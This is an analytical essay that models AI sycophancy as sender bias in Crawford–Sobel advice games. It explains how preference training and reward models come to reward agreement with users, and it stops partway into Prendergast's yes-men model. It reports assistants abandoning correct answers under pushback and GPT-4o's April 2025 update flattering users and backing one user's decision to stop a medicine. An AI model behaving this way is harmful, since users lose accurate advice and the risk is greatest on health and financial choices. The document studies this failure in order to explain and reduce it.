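# Sycophancy in AI advisers as sender bias in advice games

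## Advice games, sender bias and sycophancy: the basic ideas

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Economists have studied slanted advice from human experts for much longer. Since the early 1980s, their standard tool has been a game between a sender, who knows some fact, and a receiver, who has to act on it. The sender's bias is a number that measures how far the sender's preferences differ from the receiver's. Treating sycophancy as sender bias makes the model the sender, the user the receiver, and the model's learned preference for agreement the bias.

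Suppose, as an example of sycophancy, that a user tells an assistant her savings fund fell by 50 per cent last year and rose by 50 per cent this year. She concludes that she is back where she started and sees no reason to change how she invests. The assistant agrees that the two moves cancel out and says that staying put is a sound plan. In fact, £100 would have fallen to £50 and then risen to only £75. Suppose also that the same assistant gives the correct figure whenever somebody simply asks for it.

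A broker who earns a fee for as long as the money stays in the fund might have given the same reply as the assistant. Economists have an exact model of the broker, which gives the direction of the slant and a way to compute how much information the advice still conveys. The assistant earns no fee, but its developers trained it on human judgements of its replies, and the people who judged them may well have liked hearing that they were right. Whether the broker's model also fits the assistant depends on the form of the bias it learned and on whether it does what a sender does in the game.

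### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when nobody can verify it and sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. The message can affect that payoff only by influencing what the receiver does.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can be informative. The words themselves don't change anyone's payoff, but people respond to them, and where a mistake by the listener also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If an able Sally would find the easy job boring and a less able Sally would find the hard one too stressful, she will tell the employer her true ability, and the employer can believe her. If instead the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the claim carries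 no information.

In a third case, between these two, ability varies by degrees. Sally wants the employer to think she is somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she cannot do. According to *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) course slides on cheap talk, Thomas Schelling contrasted common and opposed interests as early as 1960, and the intermediate cases prompted the model economists now use.

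### The Crawford–Sobel game

That model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Its simplest version runs as follows.

The state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sender learns ω. The sender then sends the receiver any message they choose, and the receiver reads it and picks an action a. The receiver's loss is (a − ω)², so the best action for the receiver is ω itself. The sender's loss is (a − ω − b)², so the sender wants the action ω + b. The message affects these losses only through the receiver's action. The constant b is the sender's bias, and both parties know it along with the rest of the setup.

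In the savings example, ω could stand for the share of her original money that the user still has, which is 0.75. A broker with b = 0.1 would like her to act as though it were 0.85. If the share were 0.4, the broker would like her to act as though it were 0.5. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of the experiments on such games, describes this as a constant incentive to exaggerate. Both parties still want a higher action when the state is higher, and this shared interest leaves room for useful talk.

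Because losses are squared, the receiver's best action after any message is the average of ω over all the states in which the sender would have sent that message.

Plain honesty cannot last here. If the receiver believed every stated number, a sender who had learned that ω is 0.5 would announce 0.5 + b. If the receiver subtracted a discount c from every claim, the sender would announce 0.5 + b + c. Farrell and Rabin point out that some information can still get through, because a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver reacts in only a few distinct ways, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender.

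Turning this into a prediction requires the idea of an equilibrium, which is a pair of rules such that neither party would gain by changing only its own. The sender's rule fixes a message for each state, and the receiver's rule fixes an action for each message. Sobel's lecture slides on the model, *Cheap Talk* (2007), break this into three conditions. The sender chooses the best message in every state, given how the receiver reacts. The receiver chooses the best action after every message, given what it then believes. The receiver derives those beliefs from the sender's actual rule by Bayes's rule, so it is not fooled on average.

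Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, which economists call babbling. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to choose them with care, and if the messages are unrelated to the state, the receiver is right to ignore them. The receiver therefore acts on the prior alone, picks a = 1/2 every time, and has a mean loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. No rule of rationality excludes babbling, but Farrell and Rabin regard it as absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, because listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and only then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

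### Why the sender speaks in intervals

Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their game, the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. This is called a partition equilibrium, and babbling is the case with a single interval.

To see why, take a lower and a higher action that the sender can bring about in equilibrium. In some state t the sender is indifferent between them. With squared losses, the action the sender wants in that state, t + b, is then halfway between the two. The sender prefers the lower action only in states below t, so a receiver who takes the lower action knows that the state is at most t, and that action can be no greater than t. The halfway point is therefore at least b above the lower action, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. Only finitely many actions with such gaps fit between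 0 and 1, so a sender with any bias can bring about only finitely many, however many messages are available.

The same indifference fixes the lengths of the intervals. Let x, y and z be three successive boundaries. After hearing that the state lies between x and y, the receiver picks the midpoint (x + y)/2; after hearing that it lies between y and z, the midpoint (y + z)/2. A sender whose state is exactly y must be indifferent between these two actions, or else senders just to one side of y would rather send their neighbours' message. So y + b must be halfway between the two midpoints:

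y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A sender at the boundary wants an action slightly above the truth, so it will claim the higher interval unless that interval is wide enough for its midpoint to overshoot the action the sender wants. High claims therefore end up vaguer than low ones, which can stay more precise because they go against the interest of a sender with an upward bias.

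It remains to count the intervals. If the first has length ℓ and there are N of them, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum must equal 1. The first interval needs a positive length, so the condition is

2bN(N − 1) < 1

The largest N that satisfies it is the greatest number of intervals the sender can credibly distinguish, and every smaller number gives an equilibrium too. (For general preferences the argument takes more care. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original existence proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

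If b = 0.1, the adviser, who is the sender, would like to shift the decision by a tenth of the scale. The left side is 0.4 with N = 2, which is below 1, and 1.2 with N = 3, which is above 1, so the sender can convey at most two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the second has length 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The sender in effect says "low" when ω is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender whose state is exactly 0.3 wants the action 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so is indifferent between the two messages.

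Two intervals can exist only if 4b is less than 1. Once b reaches 1/4, the first interval has shrunk to nothing and only babbling is left, so the receiver gains nothing by asking.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated the most informative partition for several values of b, to compare with how language models behaved in the sender's role. The table gives their values, plus rows for b = 0, 0.10 and 0.25 calculated from the same formulas.

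| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Lengths of the intervals | Receiver's mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | full revelation | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

A small bias can cause much larger errors because the receiver can no longer believe precise messages. At b = 0.01, the sender wants to move the decision by one hundredth of the scale, yet the top interval covers more than a quarter of it, and the receiver's typical error (the square root of the mean loss) is about 0.057, nearly six times the bias.

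The sender is worse off too. In each of these equilibria, the sender's mean loss equals the receiver's mean loss plus b². At b = 0.1 that is about 0.041, whereas a sender who could guarantee honesty would lose only 0.01, so the broker would be better off if unable to lie. Before learning the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, which is why Crawford and Sobel proposed it as the natural outcome.

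Later theorists gave this choice firmer support. Wolitzky reports that Chen, Kartik and Sobel test an equilibrium by checking whether a sender who has learned the lowest possible state would gain by proving it. Babbling with b = 0.1 fails this test because that sender wants the action 0.1 but faces 0.5, a loss of 0.16, and could cut the loss to 0.01 by proving that the state is 0. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because the same sender gets the action 0.15, a loss of 0.0025, and would do worse by proving the state. The test has some intuitive appeal, since a sender with an upward bias has little reason to fake the lowest state and the receiver can therefore believe that claim.

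Many questions put to assistants have only a few possible answers. Wolitzky considers a state that can be only 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Full honesty is not an equilibrium when b = 3/16, because a sender in state 0 wants the action 3/16, and claiming 1/4 misses it by 1/16 while the truth misses it by 3/16. But if b is 1/8 or less, the nearest lie overshoots by at least as much as the truth falls short, and full honesty is an equilibrium. A small constant bias therefore does no damage on a question with two widely separated answers.

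### Sycophancy and preference training

An assistant that confirms a true belief is not being sycophantic. The savings reply is sycophantic because agreeing with the user makes it less accurate. Researchers do not always make this distinction when they measure sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical queries that recorded sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Only the second figure clearly meets the definition, and it is about a quarter of the first. Both figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of the kind of behaviour than of how often it happens now.

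Sycophancy does not always concern a fact that one could look up. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a way to measure and reduce sycophancy, points to later work on "social sycophancy", where a model flatters the user's conduct or self-image. ω is harder to specify in such cases, though the definition still covers them under sound judgement.

The usual suspected cause of sycophancy is preference training, in which developers fit a language model to human judgements of its output. Raters, who may be paid labellers or ordinary users, read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to replies that raters would tend to choose. They then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting behaviour.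 The facts affect this process only through the raters' choices. If raters punish contradiction more than they reward correction, replies that agree with a false view will on average score higher than replies that correct it, and training will push the language model toward agreeing.

### The model as sender

In the proposed mapping, the language model is the sender and the user is the receiver. The fact the user needs is the state ω, and what the user then believes or does is the action a. The bias comes from a preference for agreement instilled by preference training, instead of from a broker's fee. If the mapping holds, the analysis above can be used to work out how much an adviser with a given bias can still convey, and which changes would let it convey more.

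Its weak point may be the form of the bias. A broker with b = 0.1 is biased upward with every client. Suppose a second user has the same fund but is convinced that only half her money is left. The broker would still want her to believe that she has more than 0.75, while a sycophantic assistant would confirm 0.5. The assistant's error is now downward instead of upward, even though the fund's value is the same, so its bias must depend on what the user already believes.

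There is some evidence for this reading. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work from 2025 in which models shifted toward users' beliefs by more than Bayes's rule allows. The controlled experiments that *SWAY* reviews found substantially more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and still more when users phrased the matter in the first person. A fixed b does not explain these results, and in the Crawford–Sobel game the receiver does not speak before the sender does. The case of few answers also supports this reading, because an assistant that confirms a clearly false claim on a yes-or-no question has either a very large constant bias or a bias of another kind.

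The other open question is whether a trained model is a sender in this sense. The sender in the game knows the state ω, cares about the receiver's action, and chooses each message based on how the receiver will react. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a 2025 study that traced sycophancy to the late layers of the network, where models overrode facts they had learned in favour of the user's view. This suggests that models meet the first condition, knowing ω, at least some of the time.

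The assumption that the sender cares about the receiver's action is more doubtful. In cheap talk, the message itself carries no payoff, but a reward model scores the message and has no access to what the user does afterwards. Timing is a further difficulty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right model for language models because a language model replies after seeing the input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. But training has already settled how the model tends to reply before the user types anything, which looks closer to a rule fixed in advance than to a fresh choice in each state.

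The game also requires the user, as receiver, to know the sender's bias b. In equilibrium, the receiver takes b into account when interpreting each message, so reassurance from the broker counts for less than the same reassurance from a friend. People who talk to agreeable models seem to do nearly the opposite. In experiments that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews, participants trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated them as less biased.

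## How preference training produces a reward for agreement

A broker's bias comes from a fee, and anyone who reads the contract can work out how large the bias is. A language model's closest equivalent to that contract is its reward model, but nobody wrote a reward for agreement into it. Researchers have gathered evidence on how raters' choices affect the reward model's scores and how those scores affect the language model's behaviour, and a theory published in 2026 connects these steps.

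### What raters' choices reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. These models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe current assistants. The study's findings about the data and reward model behind such assistants matter more.

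The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. A logistic regression then used those features to predict which reply the rater preferred. It was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data, which suggests that the features cover much of what drove the choices.

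Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters would choose, though not always the strongest. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement was one modest influence among several.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared a reply that persuasively agreed with the user against two corrections, one with an explanation of the error and one without. The agreeing reply scored higher than the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

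The 95% figure overstates the problem because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model, while the bare correction gave no reasons. The 45% figure is the fairer comparison. Crowd-workers who judged the same agreeing replies against the explained corrections mostly chose the corrections, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the user in the dialogue and could not look anything up.

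The effects of optimising Anthropic's models against this reward model are harder to interpret. Best-of-N selection, one way to do this, draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 32 replies per prompt, the chosen replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. Yet during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such attributions and to slant its feedback toward what the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

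Sycophancy has persisted in models released since that study. The Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский) describes work at Stanford on how known weaknesses of language models changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three grew stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

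### How training amplifies a difference in reward

A theory of preference training has to explain how one reward model can lower sycophancy in one setting and raise it in another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer such a theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.) They first treat the reward model as fixed and ask how behaviour changes as training optimises more strongly for its reward.

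Take a prompt x in which the user states a false view. Before this stage of training, the model gives each possible reply y some probability, π_base(y | x), and these probabilities make up its base policy. The reward model gives the reply a score r(x, y). Training weighs the average score against the penalty for straying from this base policy, and the optimisation strength β sets how little the penalty counts. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

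π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. A reply that the base policy would never produce still has zero probability, so this kind of training can only make existing replies more or less common. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels.

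Now let A equal 1 if a reply endorses the user's view and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A is then the probability of agreement. After training, that average is the base-policy mean of A · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original mean of A leaves

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over replies from the base policy. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to carry larger weights than correcting ones. The covariance depends on the base policy as well as on the reward model, which may be why Sharma and colleagues saw movement in both directions.

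If p is the base probability of agreement, training multiplies the odds of agreement, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the average weight of agreeing replies to the average weight of correcting replies.

Suppose that 20% of an assistant's replies to the saver in the earlier example agree that she is back where she started, and that each of these replies has a reward exactly 0.5 higher than every correction. With β = 4, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e^(4 × 0.5) = e², or about 7.4, from 0.25 to about 1.85. The probability of agreement therefore rises from 20% to about 65%.

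With the reward difference kept at 0.5, the same calculation gives these probabilities of agreement after training for other starting points and strengths.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| 20% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 64.9% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that preference training has almost nothing to amplify when the base model is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes. The top row shows this for weak and moderate training. Under strong training, however, an assistant that at first agreed once in a hundred times ends up agreeing more than a third of the time.

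When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula reduces to

change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · Δ

where Δ is the reward gap, the mean reward of agreeing replies minus the mean reward of correcting ones. Since β and p(1 − p) are positive, the sign of Δ alone decides the direction. In the example, this approximation predicts a rise of 4 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.32, to 52%, so at β = 4 it already falls well short of the exact 65%.

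With stronger training, the sign of Δ can even give the wrong direction of change, because exponential weighting gives the highest-scoring replies in each group much more weight than the average ones. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which explain the error unusually well, score 3. The mean score of the corrections is 0.15, so Δ is 0.85 in favour of agreement. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 26% at β = 1 but falls to 8% at β = 2, where each excellent correction has a weight of e^6, about 400, against 7.4 for an agreeing reply. Agreement can also rise when the average correction scores higher than the average agreeing reply, if a few agreeing replies score extremely well.

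Best-of-N selection works similarly, but it weights each reply by its rank. If a fraction U of the base policy's replies score no higher than a given reply, selection multiplies that reply's probability by N · U^(N − 1). A larger N favors higher-ranked replies more strongly, so the best-scoring replies of each kind again matter more than the average ones.

### From comparisons to the reward gap

The reward gap has to come from the raters, and the standard method of fitting reward models makes the link explicit. Under that method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P that a rater chooses reply y over reply y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

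P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Solving for the difference gives r(y) − r(y′) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the rater's choice. A reward difference of 0.5 therefore means raters choose the agreeing reply about 62% of the time. In the worked example, this preference was enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65%.

Even a 6-point effect, the upper limit that Sharma and colleagues found for one feature, is not negligible. If raters chose agreeing replies 56% of the time, the difference in reward would be 0.24, and with β = 4 agreement would rise from 20% to about 40%. The value of β is only illustrative, but the calculation shows how a preference too slight to notice in any one rater could become conspicuous in a trained model.

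Replies differ within each group, so the general result needs an average. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can create a gap between the two groups. Their statistic B is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, taken over all mixed pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two replies' scores. Averaging these differences gives the difference between the group averages, so B equals Δ.

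B measures a preference for whatever view the prompt contains, so it can be positive for users on both sides of the same question. Raters who favour agreement would reward a reply telling one saver that she has all her money and another telling a second saver that she has lost half of it, if that is what each believes. A developer cannot cancel this preference by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side, though that might work for a political slant. Raters might favour agreement because they share the user's mistake or because agreement seems kinder.

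Δ can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most mixed pairs, because the scores also depend on how decisively a reply loses. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse the user's error so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing replies and −4.6 for the crude ones, and their weighted average is about −0.09. The reward model would score corrections higher on average, and weak training would make agreement rarer.

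Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur however large the majority for agreement, but large majorities require implausibly extreme numbers. If 95% of agreeing replies each won 95% of their comparisons, for an overall majority of about 90%, the remaining 5% would have to win less than once in 10^24 comparisons to make the gap negative. In practice, a reversal is a concern only when the majority is slim.

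There may be no single set of scores that fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which B is about 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap Δ of −0.07. They also bound how far Δ can fall below B. Let ε be the average error of the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then Δ is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.02/0.09, or 0.22, so a B of 0.5 would guarantee a gap of at least 0.28.

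### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have a positive gap, using three public models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Their prompts came from the test questions that Sharma's team had released, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's answer. A language model wrote 128 replies to each prompt, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first and correct the user. The researchers compared the mean scores of the two sets.

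The agreeing replies had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user disputed an answer than when the user suggested one. Because these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, a developer who looked at the average over all prompts could easily miss that they favoured agreement on a large minority.

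These numbers are less precise than the theory. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging style would show a positive gap even if it did not reward agreement itself. Some of the questions are also odd. In one of the printed prompts, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing would not mislead anyone.

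Their other experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different language model. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less so on prompts with a negative one. Some success was to be expected, since the same reward model supplied the gap and selected the replies. But the gap was measured on replies that one model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted how selection changed the ordinary replies of another. A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version without it, though this compares only one pair of models.

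No raters took part in either experiment, so the claim that comparisons produce the gap still depends on the theory and on the earlier regression by Sharma and colleagues.

### Biases that ignore the user's view

Reward models can overvalue things other than agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, the older DeBERTa and four near the top of a public ranking, and found several biases unrelated to what the user believes.

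Length is the most familiar bias. DeBERTa gave higher scores to long-winded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that fault, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it out by 22.6% on average. The scores also depended on the correct option's position in a list, and weakly on how closely a reply resembled the style of particular language models.

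Biases of this kind resemble the constant bias b of the Crawford–Sobel game. A reward model that penalises doubt does so for every user, just as the broker slants advice upward for every client. In both cases, an outsider can learn the direction of the slant without knowing anything about who is asking. The resemblance is loose, because b is a distance on the scale of the state, whereas these biases concern the form of the message.

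A bias toward agreement favors different answers for different users. To measure it, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the suggested answer scored highest. An ideal reward model would score a wrong suggestion highest 0% of the time and a right one highest 100% of the time.

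| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa's rate of agreement hardly depends on whether the user is right. The AllenAI model almost always rewards agreement with a correct user, but it also rewards agreement with a mistaken one more than half the time, on questions it can otherwise answer. The Skywork-Llama model, whose base is of the same family and size, rewards agreement with a mistaken user about half as often, so the rate depends heavily on how developers train a reward model. Size may also help, since the larger Skywork-Qwen model rewards such agreement much less often than the smaller one. Shapira and colleagues found no such benefit among the three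 older reward models they tested, but those also differed in design and training data.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the whole exchange into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over examples that had a feature, such as an expression of doubt, and over examples that lacked it. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and they subtracted the part of each list that lay along it. This correction reduced the biases about length, doubt and, in most cases, position. At worst, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

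Whenever the correction reduced the reward models' preference for agreeing with wrong suggestions, it also reduced their preference for agreeing with right ones or had some other drawback. Fein and colleagues conclude that these reward models represent agreement along much the same direction as useful signals. Agreement is harder to single out than length because it is a fault only when the user is wrong, whereas an answer's length does not depend on the facts.

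### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update responsible, which the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

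By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

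The reward gap of a combined signal is the weighted average of the separate gaps. Suppose the primary signal has a gap of −0.3 and the users' ratings have a gap of +0.5. With 10% of the weight on the ratings, the combined gap is −0.22 and training discourages agreement. Once the ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight, the gap turns positive and the same training encourages agreement. A developer could pass that threshold without adding any signal that is bad on its own. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal or a test that isolates the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The numbers here therefore only illustrate how such a reversal could happen.

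OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation of sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the trial users had responded well. That trial relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. Users who give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them will also tend to like a model trained on their thumbs-up, so a trial that measures what they like cannot expose the error.

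ChatGPT users rated replies to views they had stated themselves, whereas Sharma's crowd-workers judged other people's conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the rater is the person who stated the view, but they have not tested this.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI said after the rollback that it would make sycophancy evaluations part of its release process. Developers now also discuss sycophancy in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which, judging by the name, err in the opposite direction. Such responses would be expected if Anthropic's training had the same problem as the correction that Fein and colleagues tried, and made the model less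 ready to agree with users who are right.

A more recent change at OpenAI shows that flattery and sycophancy can vary separately. On 29 October 2026 the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae, citing the supplement to the system card, reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its length-adjusted score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder version of that set from 27.2 to 22.8.

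These figures do not show that less flattery caused the errors, since the replies also became about 12% shorter and OpenAI may have changed other things. They also do not show whether the model now agrees with false claims less often, since it could agree just as readily in a cooler tone. Infobae cites the specialist site Mixed, which noted that OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results on flattery.

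## Yes-men: when a rater takes agreement as a sign of quality

Shapira and colleagues start with raters who choose agreeing replies and work out how training on those choices affects the model. Their theory does not explain why a rater would choose agreement. She may simply enjoy it. But a rater who wants only accurate information can also end up rewarding agreement, because when she cannot observe the truth, her own opinion may be the best standard she has for judging the adviser's work.

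### A manager who cannot observe the truth

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives the standard model of this problem. A worker has to find something out for a manager, such as how many weeks a project will take. Careful research takes effort, so he will do it only if his pay depends on how well he does it. But the model has no objective measure of his output, as Boot, Milbourn and Thakor (2002) point out in *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting*. The manager can only compare his report with her own estimate of the same quantity, so she pays him more the closer his report is to her estimate.

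The scheme rewards careful research. Both estimates aim at the same truth, so a worker who does his research carefully will on average come closer to the manager's figure than one who guesses. If he knew nothing about her opinion, he could do no better than report what he found. But workers usually have some idea of what the boss thinks. A report somewhere between the worker's finding and what he believes she thinks is likely to be closer to her estimate than his finding alone, so he shades his report toward her opinion.

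The worker's desire to conform follows from the firm's need to make the worker exert effort. Nobody in the model likes flattery, and the worker has no stake in how long the project takes. The Crawford–Sobel game, by contrast, assumes the sender's bias.

### The example in numbers

The following example is not Prendergast's. Let ω be the true number of weeks, and suppose that before anyone investigates, every value is equally plausible (a flat prior). The worker's finding differs from ω by a random error with variance 1, and the manager's estimate differs from ω by a random error with variance 4. The worker also has a hint of the manager's estimate, and the hint differs from that estimate by a random error with variance 4. The three errors are independent.

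The worker wants to minimise the expected squared distance between his report and the manager's estimate, so he should report his best guess of that estimate. His finding misses her estimate with variance 1 + 4 = 5, because both his error and hers come between the two figures. The hint misses it with variance only 4. The best guess weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the weight on the hint is

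(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/5) = 5/9

and his report is

report = (4/9) × finding + (5/9) × hint

In his report, the subordinate gives more than half the weight to what he thinks the manager already believes, although the variance of her error is four times that of his. If he estimates that the project will take 14.5 weeks and thinks she expects 10, he reports 12.

A manager who understands the scheme can partly undo this. She knows her own estimate, so she can subtract 5/9 of it from the report and divide the rest by 4/9. She cannot remove the error in the hint, because she does not know exactly what the worker thought she thought. What she recovers is his finding plus 5/4 of the hint's error, and its error variance is

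1 + (5/4)² × 4 = 7.25

instead of 1. Suppose that her real estimate was 12 weeks, so the hint of 10 was two weeks too low. From his report of 12 she would conclude that he had found 12, when he had found 14.5.

She then combines the recovered figure with her own estimate. With the shaded report, the error variance of her final estimate is 2.58. It would be 0.8 if he had reported honestly and 4 if she had never asked him.

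A manager who has never heard of yes-men would arrive at the same final estimate as one who corrects for the shading. Both end up giving the report a weight of 0.8 and their own view a weight of 0.2, though the naive manager does so because she takes the report for an honest finding. She is also too confident in her estimate, believing that the error variance is 0.8, about a third of its real value, because she treats the worker's agreement as independent confirmation when part of it reflects her own opinion.

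The damage depends on how good the hint is.

| Error variance of the hint | Weight on the hint | Error variance of the recovered finding | Error variance of the manager's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0% | 1 | 0.80 |
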